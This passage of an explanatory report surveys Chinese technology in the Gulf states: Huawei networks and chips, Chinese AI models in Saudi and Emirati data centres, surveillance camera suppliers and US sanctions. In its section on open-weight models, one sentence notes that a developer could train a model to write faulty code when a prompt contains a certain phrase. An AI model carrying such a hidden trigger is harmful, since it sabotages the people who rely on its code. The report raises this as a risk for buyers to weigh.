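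In 2020 Moro Hub, a data-centre company owned by Dubai's electricity and water utility, agreed to launch a cloud platform with Huawei for government and private customers, according to Dubai Media Office. In Qatar, Huawei worked with local operators to install 5G in all eight stadiums for the 2022 World Cup, and it hoped the goodwill it had earned would help it build a cloud business there. Global Neighbours' *With an Eye on AI, Huawei Plans Deeper Expansion in Qatar* quotes a Huawei executive who says Qatari officials still remembered that work.

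### Offers of Ascend chips

Huawei also makes AI chips, and in 2025 it approached potential buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia about the Ascend 910B, an older model, in quantities in the low thousands, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The two countries had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, to be delivered over several years. Even 5,000 Ascends would have been less than 0.5% of that number, and each was less powerful than Nvidia's best chips.

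The offers had produced no final deal by July 2025. Potential customers in the UAE, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had shown no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open. One person described talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority as advanced, but the authority said the matter was outside its current scope.

Huawei had few chips to spare. An American official estimated that it could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Chinese customers wanted more than a million. Huawei therefore kept its better 910C chips at home and offered Gulf customers remote access to a system in China that used them. Washington worries about the reverse arrangement, in which Chinese users rent remote access to American chips.

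Gulf buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also faced a legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using the chips "anywhere in the world" could break American export rules because Huawei relies on American technology to make them. After Chinese protests the department removed that phrase, but it still warned of penalties for unapproved use. A Saudi agency that bought 3,000 Ascends would therefore have put a much larger supply of better chips at risk.

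American officials disagreed about how to respond to the offers. Some wanted to approve Nvidia sales quickly, before Huawei won customers it could later supply in bulk. Others thought that because Huawei was offering only a few thousand older chips, the United States had time to insist on strict security conditions. The second group judged Huawei's 2025 supply more accurately, but its argument weakens as Chinese production grows.

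### What replacement would involve

Removing Huawei from a working 5G network is slow and expensive. Britain decided in July 2020 that operators must remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government expected this and its earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. In the United States, where mainly small rural operators had bought Chinese equipment, replacing it was estimated to cost about $5 billion.

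Much of the cost of replacing the equipment is labour. Crews have to visit each mast, take down the old radios and put up new ones while customers keep using the network. Many early 5G networks also depend on 4G equipment from the same supplier, so an operator that replaces one may have to replace both. To change the core network, the operator has to run two systems side by side and move millions of subscribers across without cutting them off.

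Zain, for example, would find it hard to replace Huawei in its Saudi network, which has more than 5,000 5G towers. If all of them carried Huawei radios and each cost a hypothetical $100,000 to convert, Zain would pay more than $500 million, not counting lost business. Zain has also designed its new low-frequency layer to combine with its existing 5G signals, using software it wrote with Huawei. Each upgrade like this makes switching suppliers harder, because the new supplier would have to reproduce that coordination or Zain would have to accept worse service.

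In 2021, five Saudi and Emirati operators (Zain, Mobily, stc, Etisalat and du) agreed to develop Open RAN, a design in which standard connections let an operator combine radio equipment and software from different companies. In principle, they could then replace one supplier without rebuilding the rest of the network. Soliman presented this as a way for the Gulf to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing, though he also called it more expensive. So far, operators have still turned to the big suppliers. Zain chose Huawei for its low-frequency network, and stc chose Ericsson.

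A company building a new AI data centre does not face these difficulties. It has no old equipment to remove or subscribers to move, so avoiding Huawei costs only the difference in price between Huawei's switches and another supplier's. The security benefit is also greater. Inside an AI cluster, thousands of chips constantly exchange pieces of a model and its training data, often without encryption because encryption would slow them down. A compromised switch there could expose far more than a compromised phone mast. It therefore makes sense for Washington to insist on keeping Huawei out of AI clusters before phone networks.

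### Keeping the AI side separate

Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, has accepted that condition. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Three weeks later the United States approved chips for Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42, giving each company computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors. The approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

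Amin's promise was easy to make because Humain was new and had no Huawei equipment to replace. The promise covers only Humain's own purchases. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world's largest AI token exporter* reports that Humain formed a joint venture with stc in December 2025 to build AI data centres, with stc holding 49%. Humain also relies on an stc subsidiary, center3, for its connections to the rest of the country and abroad. Huawei is one of stc's main suppliers, so a Huawei customer will partly own the data centres that house the American chips.

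If Humain encrypts everything that leaves the building, equipment on the outside lines can record little beyond the volume and destination of the traffic. It matters more who supplies the switches inside the joint venture's data centres and who has the passwords to manage them, and an inspector could check both. The UAE raises a different concern, because officials have alleged that G42 itself passed technology to Huawei, and a rule about buying equipment would not prevent such a transfer.

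Gulf companies and regulators have continued to sign agreements with Huawei. Kuwait's regulator signed a memorandum with the company in July 2026 on AI, cloud computing and 5G-Advanced, though the areas of cooperation listed by CITRA (2026) are mostly training, shared expertise and exploratory work. In November 2026, Huawei was the headline sponsor of a large mobile industry conference in Doha, according to Gulf Times' *Huawei highlights AI-powered innovation, next-generation connectivity and strategic partnerships at MWC26 Doha* (2026).

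Jin (2026), in *Huawei доверили организацию внутренних сетей в Саудовской Аравии*, reports that the Saudi tower company TAWAL agreed with Huawei in September 2026 to speed up network development in the kingdom. Washington had approved Humain's chips ten months earlier. Saudi Arabia seems to have given up Huawei where the Americans made it a condition, and to have left its telecom companies free to choose their suppliers.

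## Which Chinese AI companies operate in the Gulf, and on what terms?

Besides Huawei, the Chinese AI companies in the Gulf mostly rent out cloud computing, supply AI models or run self-driving taxis. They usually work through a local partner, often a state-backed one that holds a majority stake or owns the data centre. Gulf companies can also use Chinese AI without dealing with a Chinese company, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on American chips.

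The sums in the table are what companies said they would invest, which can be much more than they spend.

| Company | Business in the Gulf | Partner | Announced sum | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Cloud in Saudi Arabia | stc and other Saudi investors | Up to $500 million | Running; two data centres opened in 2022 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Cloud in Dubai | Meraas, a developer, for the first site | Not disclosed | Running; data centres opened in 2016 and 2025 |
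| Tencent Cloud | Cloud in Riyadh | None named | More than $150 million | Due to open by the end of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | AI models | Aramco Digital | None | Running in Dammam from February 2025 |
| MiniMax | Arabic AI model | Humain | Not disclosed | Test version available from September 2026 |
| WeRide | Self-driving taxis | Uber | Not disclosed | Carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh by late 2025 |
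| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Self-driving taxis | AutoGo in Abu Dhabi; Dubai's transport authority | Not disclosed | Driverless permit in Abu Dhabi, November 2025; driverless tests in Dubai, January 2026 |
| Pony.ai | Self-driving taxis | Dubai's transport authority; the Saudi project NEOM | $100 million from NEOM | Testing in Dubai from 2025 |
| Lenovo | Computer and server factory | Alat | $2 billion from Alat | Under construction in 2025, with production planned for 2026 |

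### Clouds

The Saudi state owns far more of Alibaba's Saudi cloud than Alibaba does. According to Verdict, stc holds 55%, the venture fund eWTP Arabia Capital 27%, Alibaba Cloud 10%, and two Saudi technology companies 4% each. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign fund, controls stc and is also an investor in eWTP Arabia Capital.

Alibaba's own investment also looks modest. Alibaba Cloud's *Saudi Arabia all set to be the epicenter of operations* (2020) announced plans to invest up to $500 million over five years. But stc paid 491.7 million riyals ($131 million) for its 55% stake in the venture. If the other shareholders paid in proportion to their stakes, the venture began with about $238 million, and Alibaba contributed about $24 million, or 5% of the announced $500 million. Alibaba may have spent more since then on equipment and staff.

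The venture opened two data centres in June 2022, as Qu reported in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Arab News' *Alibaba Cloud selects KAFD as key launchpad* (2023) describes its move into Riyadh's financial district a year later. Alibaba supplies the technology, so it could have substantial access despite its small shareholding.

Tencent used the word "launch" for its Riyadh cloud region before the region was operating. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent Cloud launches first Middle East cloud region in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported the launch in February 2025 and said the region would start working later that year. Months afterwards, Tencent executives told Arab News, in *Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services* (2025), that they were still finalising it. In October, Outlook Respawn's *Tencent Bets on Gaming and Super Apps for Saudi Cloud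 Expansion* (2025) reported that the region would open by the end of the year and that Tencent had new deals with two companies in the UAE, Tawasal and Klickl.

Tencent already had a less visible Saudi business. In March 2024 it helped the mobile operator Mobily build a cloud platform for corporate customers, according to EqualOcean (2025). A Saudi company using that platform would be Mobily's customer and might never know Tencent supplied the software.

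### Self-driving taxis and a computer factory

Chinese self-driving taxi companies have gone further in the Gulf than most other Chinese AI companies. WeRide, based in Guangzhou, received the UAE's first national licence for self-driving vehicles in 2023. Uber began offering WeRide's cars in Abu Dhabi in December 2024, with a safety operator on board, and some began running without one in November 2025. WeRide's cars began carrying passengers in Riyadh in October 2025.

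Baidu's agreement with Dubai is a good example of progress lagging behind targets. In March 2025, the city's transport authority and Baidu planned for 100 Apollo Go cars by the end of that year and at least 1,000 by 2028. Baidu did not receive permission to test there without a driver until January 2026.

Local authorities decide where and when these cars may run, and can withdraw a permit. They have less control over what the cars record. Each car films the streets and builds detailed maps, so it matters where the company stores that data and which engineers can access it.

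Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, is the main case in manufacturing. Under a deal agreed in May 2024, Alat, a manufacturing company owned by PIF, bought $2 billion of interest-free bonds that it could later convert into Lenovo shares, and Lenovo promised a regional headquarters and a factory in Riyadh. bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia announces $14.9bn tech investments, DeepSeek opens in Gulf* (2025) lists the deal among the new investments announced at a Riyadh technology conference, although the companies had already agreed it and the money was going to Lenovo.

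### Chinese models in Saudi data centres

At the same conference, in February 2025, officials announced that DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer whose cheap and capable models had just startled investors, had begun operating through Aramco Digital's data centres in Dammam. Aramco Digital, the technology arm of the Saudi oil company, had probably downloaded DeepSeek's models, although the announcement made it sound as if DeepSeek itself had set up in the kingdom. Tareq Amin, who had run Aramco Digital, talked about inference, which means running a finished model, and said that the data stayed in the country.

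DeepSeek's models probably ran on American chips in the Gulf. Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) describes a Dammam centre that Aramco Digital built with Groq, an American chip company, and that holds 19,000 Groq chips. Middle East AI News' *SambaNova to invest $140 million in Saudi AI infrastructure & services* (2025) reports that SambaNova, another American company, was planning that week to offer customers DeepSeek's full R1 model on its own cloud.

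DeepSeek also influenced Gulf companies by example. In Aramco's *Remarks by Ahmad Al Khowaiter at LEAP 2025* (2025), an executive of the oil company cited it as proof that capable models were not only for global technology companies. Aramco was using a 70-billion-parameter model of its own and developing one with a trillion. (The number of parameters, or weights, is a rough guide to a model's size.)

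Humain went further in September 2026 and hired the Chinese AI company MiniMax to develop an Arabic model, humain-m3. Humain's announcement, carried by GDN Online, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". MiniMax further trained its 428-billion-parameter M3 on more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of Arabic text. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reports an average score of 89.37% on seven Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Humain chose which rival models to include in the comparison.

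Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) treated the deal as a sign that Saudi Arabia was deepening its AI ties with China while it pursued American partnerships. In Liu's *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, an analyst stressed that the Saudi side gets infrastructure it can control and adapt. Both readings have some merit. Humain needed MiniMax's engineers to make the model, which is a closer tie than downloading one would have been, but it will not need them to run it.

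Humain also offers other companies' models on the same platform, Humain Node. Middle East AI News describes a plan to make models interchangeable, so that a customer can switch models without rebuilding the systems around them. If that works, Saudi Arabia can drop MiniMax much more easily than an operator can drop Huawei.

### What an open-weight model exposes

To use a Chinese open-weight model, a Gulf company downloads the model's files, copies them to its own servers and runs them with freely available software. It can then disconnect the servers from the internet. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one Nvidia H100 chip. At 8 bits, humain-m3 takes up 428 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H100s. A ministry could start with one machine, though serving millions of people takes many more chips.

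The Week is only partly right to argue that cheap open Chinese models offer Gulf states AI "without geopolitical entanglements" and that an American strategy built around chips may struggle to counter them. A country with a good free model no longer has to buy an American one, or the chips to train its own, but it still needs chips to run the model, and the best of those are American.

Whether users' data reaches China depends on who runs the model. Someone in Jeddah who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China. If she uses the same model hosted at Aramco Digital's data centre in Dammam, her question can stay there, and DeepSeek cannot see it unless the host passes it on.

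The developer can't switch off or alter a copy that someone has already downloaded, but it can withhold the next version, as Alibaba already does with some of its largest Qwen models. The developer can also restrict what users do with the files. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026), the page where the American chip company offers M3 for trial, lists a non-commercial MiniMax licence. Humain expected to release the weights of humain-m3 in October 2026 under another MiniMax licence, so even a model that Humain commissioned would come with its Chinese supplier's conditions.

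Disconnecting the server does not change what the model learned in training. Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid questions about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen killings, or repeat the official line. Further training can reduce the censorship, but somebody has to do it and test the result. Perplexity, an American search company, released a retrained DeepSeek model in February 2025 that answered many of the questions the original avoided. A developer could in principle also train a model to write faulty code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and a buyer would find that very hard to detect.

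### K2 Think, from Qwen to a home-made base

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42 launched K2 Think, a model for mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning, in Abu Dhabi in September 2025 (MBZUAI and G42, 2025). It is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the university's researchers started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B because it was a convenient size and Alibaba had released it without tuning it for reasoning, which made it a good test of their own training method.

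K2 Think's developers first trained it on a public collection of worked solutions from a research team at the Chinese property company Beike. Then they gave it nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones, using a method published by DeepSeek. When a user asks something, a second model drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and another model picks the best. The public version ran on hardware from Cerebras, an American company, at about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times the usual speed.

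So an Emirati university had combined a Chinese model, Chinese training examples and American chips without needing Alibaba's agreement. The result, K2 Think, was strong for its size. It averaged 68.0% across four sets of competition mathematics, just ahead of OpenAI's much larger open model GPT-OSS 120B at 67.2%. Some of that score came from letting K2 Think choose among three answers while its rivals had one. Without the planning and the extra answers, its average on the same problems works out at 63.6%, below both GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's V3.1.

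Cheng and colleagues tested whether K2 Think would refuse harmful requests, leak personal information or comply with trick prompts, but they did not test for political censorship. Training on mathematics is unlikely to change how a model answers questions about Taiwan, so K2 Think may well have answered them as Qwen did. Users had no published results that would let them check.

The university then replaced the Chinese base with a 70-billion-parameter model that its researchers trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model beat Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the much larger Qwen3-235B. The researchers also published the training data, so outsiders can look for what shaped the model's answers, which nobody outside Alibaba can do with Qwen.

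In January 2026 the university rebuilt K2 Think on this base. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the new version "fully sovereign", meaning that the university's institute made the base model and selected all the data. The institute didn't create all of that data, as some of the science questions came from a collection published by Nvidia. The switch ended K2 Think's dependence on Qwen four months after the first version came out. The university could do this because it had the money, chips and staff to train a large model, which a company in Muscat or Manama probably lacks.

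On 3 September 2026, Saudi Arabia's Humain announced the model it had commissioned from MiniMax, and the Abu Dhabi university released K2 Horizon, six models of its own with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, and The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) presented the K2 Horizon models as fully open. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, the promised training data had not appeared a day later, although the licence let anyone use the models commercially.

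### Gulf money in Chinese AI

Gulf funds have invested in some of the same companies. Prosperity7, Aramco's venture capital fund, was a minority investor in a funding round of about $400 million for the Beijing model developer Zhipu in 2024. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, accusing it of helping China's military, but this does not prohibit owning its shares. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund, was among the investors that had committed in advance to buy MiniMax shares, months before Humain announced its Arabic model.

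G42, by contrast, said in early 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, after American officials objected to its Chinese ties. MGX, also from Abu Dhabi, later bought into TikTok's American business with Washington's approval. Under the deal, completed in January 2026, MGX, the American software company Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake each hold 15% of the venture that runs TikTok in the United States, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. MGX's purchase is poor evidence of closeness to China, because it helped carry out a sale that American law had forced on ByteDance.

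### Why the companies come, and what Gulf partners ask

Most of the Chinese companies are in the Gulf to find customers. Tencent's cloud chief told Arab News that the Saudi region was a "major growth opportunity", and the company is focusing on games and on apps that combine messaging, payments and shopping. Robotaxi companies have fewer markets to choose from, because the United States decided in January 2025 to ban Chinese software from connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. Wealthy Gulf cities want the cars and issue permits quickly.

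The Gulf's other attraction is capital. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain plans an AI investment fund of $10 billion or more, which will back only companies that do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Those conditions would suit a Chinese developer that is short of chips, but American rules on who may use the chips in those data centres would still apply to it.

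A Gulf office may also help a Chinese company distance itself from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing when it sells abroad. This probably helps with customers more than with governments. A Chinese company that moves its sales team to Riyadh is still subject to US chip controls, and Chinese authorities still have power over its founders and engineers in China.

Gulf partners have set their own limits, mostly to protect their supply of American technology. Alat's chief executive, Amit Midha, said in May 2024 that Alat would pull out of China if the United States asked. He added that American officials had so far wanted only separate supply chains. Later that month, Alat agreed to put $2 billion into Lenovo.

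G42 and Humain face greater pressure. Hancock reports that G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence only until 2027 and has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told her that both companies want to stay inside the American AI system. A Chinese shareholder would make that harder.

They have so far treated Chinese models as less of a problem than Chinese equipment or owners. Amin promoted DeepSeek in February 2025 and promised that October never to buy Huawei equipment. Eleven months later, as head of Humain, he announced the MiniMax model. American companies make much the same distinction. Nvidia, for example, offers MiniMax's M3.

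## What Chinese surveillance technology do Gulf cities use?

Gulf cities use thousands of Chinese cameras, mainly from Hikvision and Dahua, which together held over a third of the world market for security cameras in 2021. Huawei and the Hong Kong company SenseTime also sell software that analyses the footage. But Gulf police have bought just as readily from Japan, Israel, Europe and the United States, and their systems usually combine products from several suppliers.

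### From camera to command centre

A safe city links cameras, sensors and analysis software for policing and city management. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) counts a city as a safe city only if, besides cameras, it has a platform that combines the video with police records and other data, and a command centre where officers act on the results.

Suppose police are looking for a man wanted for fraud, and he walks past a camera outside a metro station. A fibre or mobile network carries the video to a police server, where software finds his face, converts it into a string of numbers and compares that string with those made from photographs of wanted people. If two strings are similar enough, an alert appears in the command centre, where an officer should compare the pictures before sending a patrol. Number plates are easier to match because the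 software only has to read the characters and look them up.

Even accurate face recognition software produces many false alerts when it scans a crowd. If 500,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, police get 50 false alerts. If it also finds nine of the ten wanted people in the crowd, 50 of the 59 alerts (85%) are wrong. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) cites an independent review that found a similar error rate, 81%, in trials by London's police, although American government tests of database searches showed failures falling to 0.2% by 2018.

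Hikvision and Dahua are strongest in cameras. Huawei, whose networks also carry data in all six Gulf states, sells the central platform, and SenseTime sells recognition software. Their competitors in the Gulf include NEC of Japan and Idemia of France in face recognition and the American company IBM in video analysis. Another competitor is BriefCam, an Israeli company owned by Canon, whose software searches stored video for details such as a woman in a red dress. Presight AI, a local supplier that is part of Abu Dhabi's G42 group, sells software that identifies people and tracks their routes. Deccan Herald described the software in 2023 as nearly identical to products popular with Chinese police.

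The platform matters more than the cameras because it holds the watch lists and search results. It is also the part outsiders know least about. Greitens found no systematic data on which company supplies each layer of a given city's system.

### Dubai's Oyoon

Dubai's police sought face recognition well before they launched Oyoon ("eyes"), the best-documented system in the Gulf. Procurement records reviewed by BuzzFeed News in 2019 show that they looked for face- and voice-recognition products from mid-2016 onward, including one from NEC and one from the American company Nuance. In February 2017 a senior officer described a plan to compare CCTV pictures with photographs of wanted people and alert officers on patrol, according to Biometric Update's *Dubai Police turn to AI and biometrics for crime prevention*.

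Oyoon followed in January 2018. Police told The National that they would install it over two years and that some cameras would warn suspected thieves aloud that an officer was watching. Milipol's *UAE AI Surveillance Model Moves from Cameras to Command Intelligence* mentions tens of thousands of cameras at launch, while the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice puts the number at over 5,000. The larger figure may include every linked camera, and the smaller only those in certain places.

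Gulf News reported that, by the police's own count, Oyoon's face recognition led to 319 arrests in 2018. Without the number of false alerts, it is hard to know how well the system works.

Hikvision had supplied Dubai with thousands of cameras by 2019, according to BuzzFeed News, but the police have said little about whose software matches faces. SenseTime was in talks with the city's technology authority, which confirmed only that the two had met in Shanghai. Dubai also requires private video systems to connect to VideoGuard, a central system that the police can use. A hotel that buys Hikvision cameras because they are cheap can therefore add Chinese equipment to the police network without the police choosing it.

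Abu Dhabi has a separate system, Falcon Eye. Middle East Eye reported in 2015 that a Swiss-based company owned by an Israeli businessman had installed it, five years before the UAE and Israel established diplomatic relations.

### Saudi Arabia and the smaller states

SenseTime's strongest known position in the Gulf is in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, invested 776 million riyals ($207 million) in a joint venture with SenseTime, according to SCAI (2022). SenseTime later won a contract with Neom, the Saudi new-city project. Biometric Update's *SenseTime wins deals in Saudi Arabia in return for investment*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes a wider arrangement in which Chinese technology companies invest in Saudi businesses to qualify for large contracts.

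Dahua (2024) announced a $200 million venture with Alat, the Saudi state manufacturer that also backed Lenovo, to build its first factory outside China. Hikvision sells through ordinary channels. UHRP (2023), a Uyghur advocacy group, lists 62,605 Hikvision camera networks in Saudi Arabia, about a tenth as many as in the United States. Many of them probably belong to shops and offices.

The last column of the table shows how far each entry depends on the companies' own word.

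| Place | Chinese supplier | What is documented | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Hikvision | Thousands of cameras | By 2019 | News report |
| UAE | Huawei | AI surveillance, product not specified | By 2019 | Feldstein's index |
| UAE | SenseTime | Plan for a regional research headquarters | 2019 | Company claim |
| Saudi Arabia | Huawei | Safe-city projects | By 2019 | Feldstein's index |
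| Saudi Arabia | SenseTime | Joint venture | 2022 | Statement by the Saudi partner |
| Saudi Arabia | SenseTime | Contract with Neom | By 2024 | News report |
| Saudi Arabia | SenseTime | Smart-city software in use across the kingdom | From 2022 | Company claim |
| Saudi Arabia | Dahua | Factory planned with Alat | 2024 | Company claim |
| Bahrain | Dahua | AI surveillance, product not specified | By 2019 | Feldstein's index |
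| Oman | Huawei | AI surveillance, product not specified | By 2019 | Feldstein's index |

Feldstein named only the British arms company BAE and the French telecom company Orange as key suppliers to Qatar. His index does not include Kuwait, probably more because public sources are scarce than because the country lacks cameras.

### What the studies can show about the Gulf

Feldstein's index, now mainly of historical interest, recorded whether each of 176 countries used AI surveillance and who supplied it. He found it in 75 countries, with Chinese technology in 63 of them and American technology in 32. One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled the index from public sources, and it does not distinguish between a country with one pilot project and a country with widespread surveillance. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* objected that it understated how widely Hikvision's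 AI cameras were already on sale. For the Gulf, the index is useful mostly as a list of suppliers, which come from many countries.

Greitens and her team studied why governments buy Chinese policing platforms, which they found in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Countries were more likely to adopt them if they had high crime rates or mattered strategically to Beijing. Only the second explanation fits the Gulf well. Its governments boast of low crime, and in 2019 the UAE's AI minister justified Dubai's cameras by citing the city's ambition to become "the safest city on earth". Chinese state loans helped to sell these systems in poorer countries but matter little to buyers this rich.

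The most ambitious study is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025). They started from Feldstein's sources, searched surveillance companies' websites and press coverage for more deals, and had people check each one. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. They compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, to distinguish a specialisation in surveillance from a general tendency to export.

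By that measure, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to have sold surveillance AI to a given country. It was also 22 points more likely to sell to autocracies and weak democracies than to other countries, while American sales showed no such difference. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 points, with a wide margin of error. Unrest had no such effect on imports from the United States.

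Surveillance deals tilt clearly towards autocracies only after allowing for wealth and for what else each country imports. Democracies are richer and buy more of everything. In Beraja and colleagues' data, the average strong democracy had 18 surveillance deals and the average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5. Greitens and Feldstein both found that a country's political system was a poor guide to whether it bought surveillance technology, but they were counting which countries had it, without those adjustments.

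These findings are hard to apply to the Gulf monarchies. The result on unrest depends on comparing a country's years of unrest with its calm years, and Dubai's police made their purchases in calm years. Beraja and colleagues also found that political institutions declined in autocracies that imported Chinese systems during unrest, but they measured institutions by the quality of elections. A country without elections already has the lowest score, so Saudi Arabia's score had almost no room to fall. They treat the decline and the imports as two results of the same tightening of control, and do not claim that the cameras caused the decline.

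### Does China export a model of rule?

At a conference in Dubai in 2019, an executive from the Chinese company Hikvision told Emirati officials that China was among the safest countries in the world thanks to its 250 million surveillance cameras. He did not mention that Hikvision had also equipped mosques and internment camps in Xinjiang.

This argument is hard to apply to the Gulf because the buyers already had the model. Gulf monarchies jailed critics long before SenseTime existed, and Dubai's police were seeking Japanese and American recognition products when SenseTime had no office outside Asia. Saudi Arabia bought mass surveillance systems from BAE and face-recognition cameras from NEC while Huawei was working on its safe cities. Beraja and colleagues also found a decline in elections, though a less certain one, among autocracies that bought American surveillance AI in years of unrest.

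A weaker but more convincing claim is that Chinese equipment may make an existing style of rule cheaper and more thorough. Chinese companies developed their products for police who wanted to prevent protest, so a Gulf interior ministry can buy features that suit it without commissioning them. Feldstein adds that automation lets a ruler depend on fewer officers, whose loyalty might fail in a crisis. A camera contract alone doesn't show that Gulf police have copied Chinese methods or laws, which would be better evidence of an exported model.

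### Can Beijing see the footage?

As with mobile networks, the risk that Beijing could obtain the data depends on who maintains the system and where the data is kept. If the police store video on their own servers, keep those servers off the internet and have their own staff maintain them, a Chinese manufacturer will struggle to see anything that Beijing could demand from it.

Malta promised that Huawei would have no direct access to its safe-city system, even for technical support. Greitens found no public information on how many contracts contain such terms, and the Gulf contracts are mostly secret. When she wrote, the United States had not published evidence of hidden access to these systems, and no public case since then shows Beijing taking footage from a Gulf city. The best-known case of Huawei staff misusing their access comes from Uganda and Zambia, where the Wall Street Journal reported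 that they helped officials spy on political opponents. That report gives residents reason to worry, but it isn't evidence of spying by China.

There is stronger evidence about Iran. From 28 February 2026, as the war began, Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, saw Iran-linked hackers searching for vulnerable Hikvision and Dahua cameras in the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait. ASIS International explains that such cameras can help an attacker see where a missile landed and correct the next shot. Some of the flaws had been known since 2017, and owners could have fixed them with an update. A Gulf government worried about foreign spying should perhaps start by checking whether its cameras are up to date, though having so many cameras from two companies makes each flaw more useful to an attacker.

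### What residents and rights groups report

Former detainees in the UAE told BuzzFeed News of beatings, electric shocks and sleep deprivation. One, the computer engineer Khaled Ahmad, said police took his phone and computer and later told him they had broken into both. They held him for five months, then apologised and deported him. He called face recognition good technology if police use it against criminals, but feared the UAE would use it to silence people. Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights activist, received a ten-year sentence in 2018 for social media posts, after the authorities had targeted his devices with spyware.

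Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* describes how the UAE reportedly watched a prominent Saudi activist living there and passed information to Riyadh, which led to her arrest. It also discusses Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The best-documented abuses in the Gulf involve phones hacked, often with Israeli tools or American help, rather than Chinese cameras. One reason may be that researchers can find traces of spyware on a phone, while someone stopped by police after a camera alert may never learn why.

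### How US sanctions affect Gulf buyers

The US Commerce Department put Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime on its Entity List in October 2019 for their part in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. That reason has mattered little in the Gulf, where all six governments signed a letter defending China's Xinjiang policy that year, though Qatar later withdrew its name.

The list restricts sales to these companies, not purchases from them, so a police force in Sharjah can order Hikvision cameras without breaking American law. However, the manufacturer could lose access to American chips or software and be unable to supply the same model or spare parts later. A Gulf partner that provides American components to a listed company is more directly affected, because it may need a licence. Alat would have to check whether it needs one for any American parts that Dahua handles.

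American procurement law affects ordinary businesses more. Since August 2020, it has barred US federal agencies, with some exceptions, from contracting with companies that rely on Hikvision, Dahua or Huawei equipment. A caterer in Doha that wants to supply the American air base at Al Udeid therefore has a reason to replace any Hikvision or Dahua cameras, but the law gives no such reason to businesses that don't seek US government contracts.

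SenseTime's Saudi venture could cause more trouble. SCAI, the partner that put in the $207 million, is now part of Humain, according to Middle East AI News' *King Saud University, SenseTime MEA launch AI innovation centre*. Humain promised the US government never to buy from Huawei, but it seems to have inherited a partnership with another company on the Entity List. According to SenseTime, the venture agreed in November 2025 to open an AI centre with King Saud University and was building a cluster of AI chips to serve it and other clients. The US government approved advanced chips for Humain that same month.

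## How are Gulf AI universities tied to China?

The Gulf's two leading AI universities rely heavily on Chinese researchers and depend on American chips. The two are King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a graduate university in Saudi Arabia, and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which made the AI model K2 Think. KAUST has tightened its rules to protect its chip supply, but so far the limits affect its computers and outside partners more than its Chinese staff and students.

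### Staff and students

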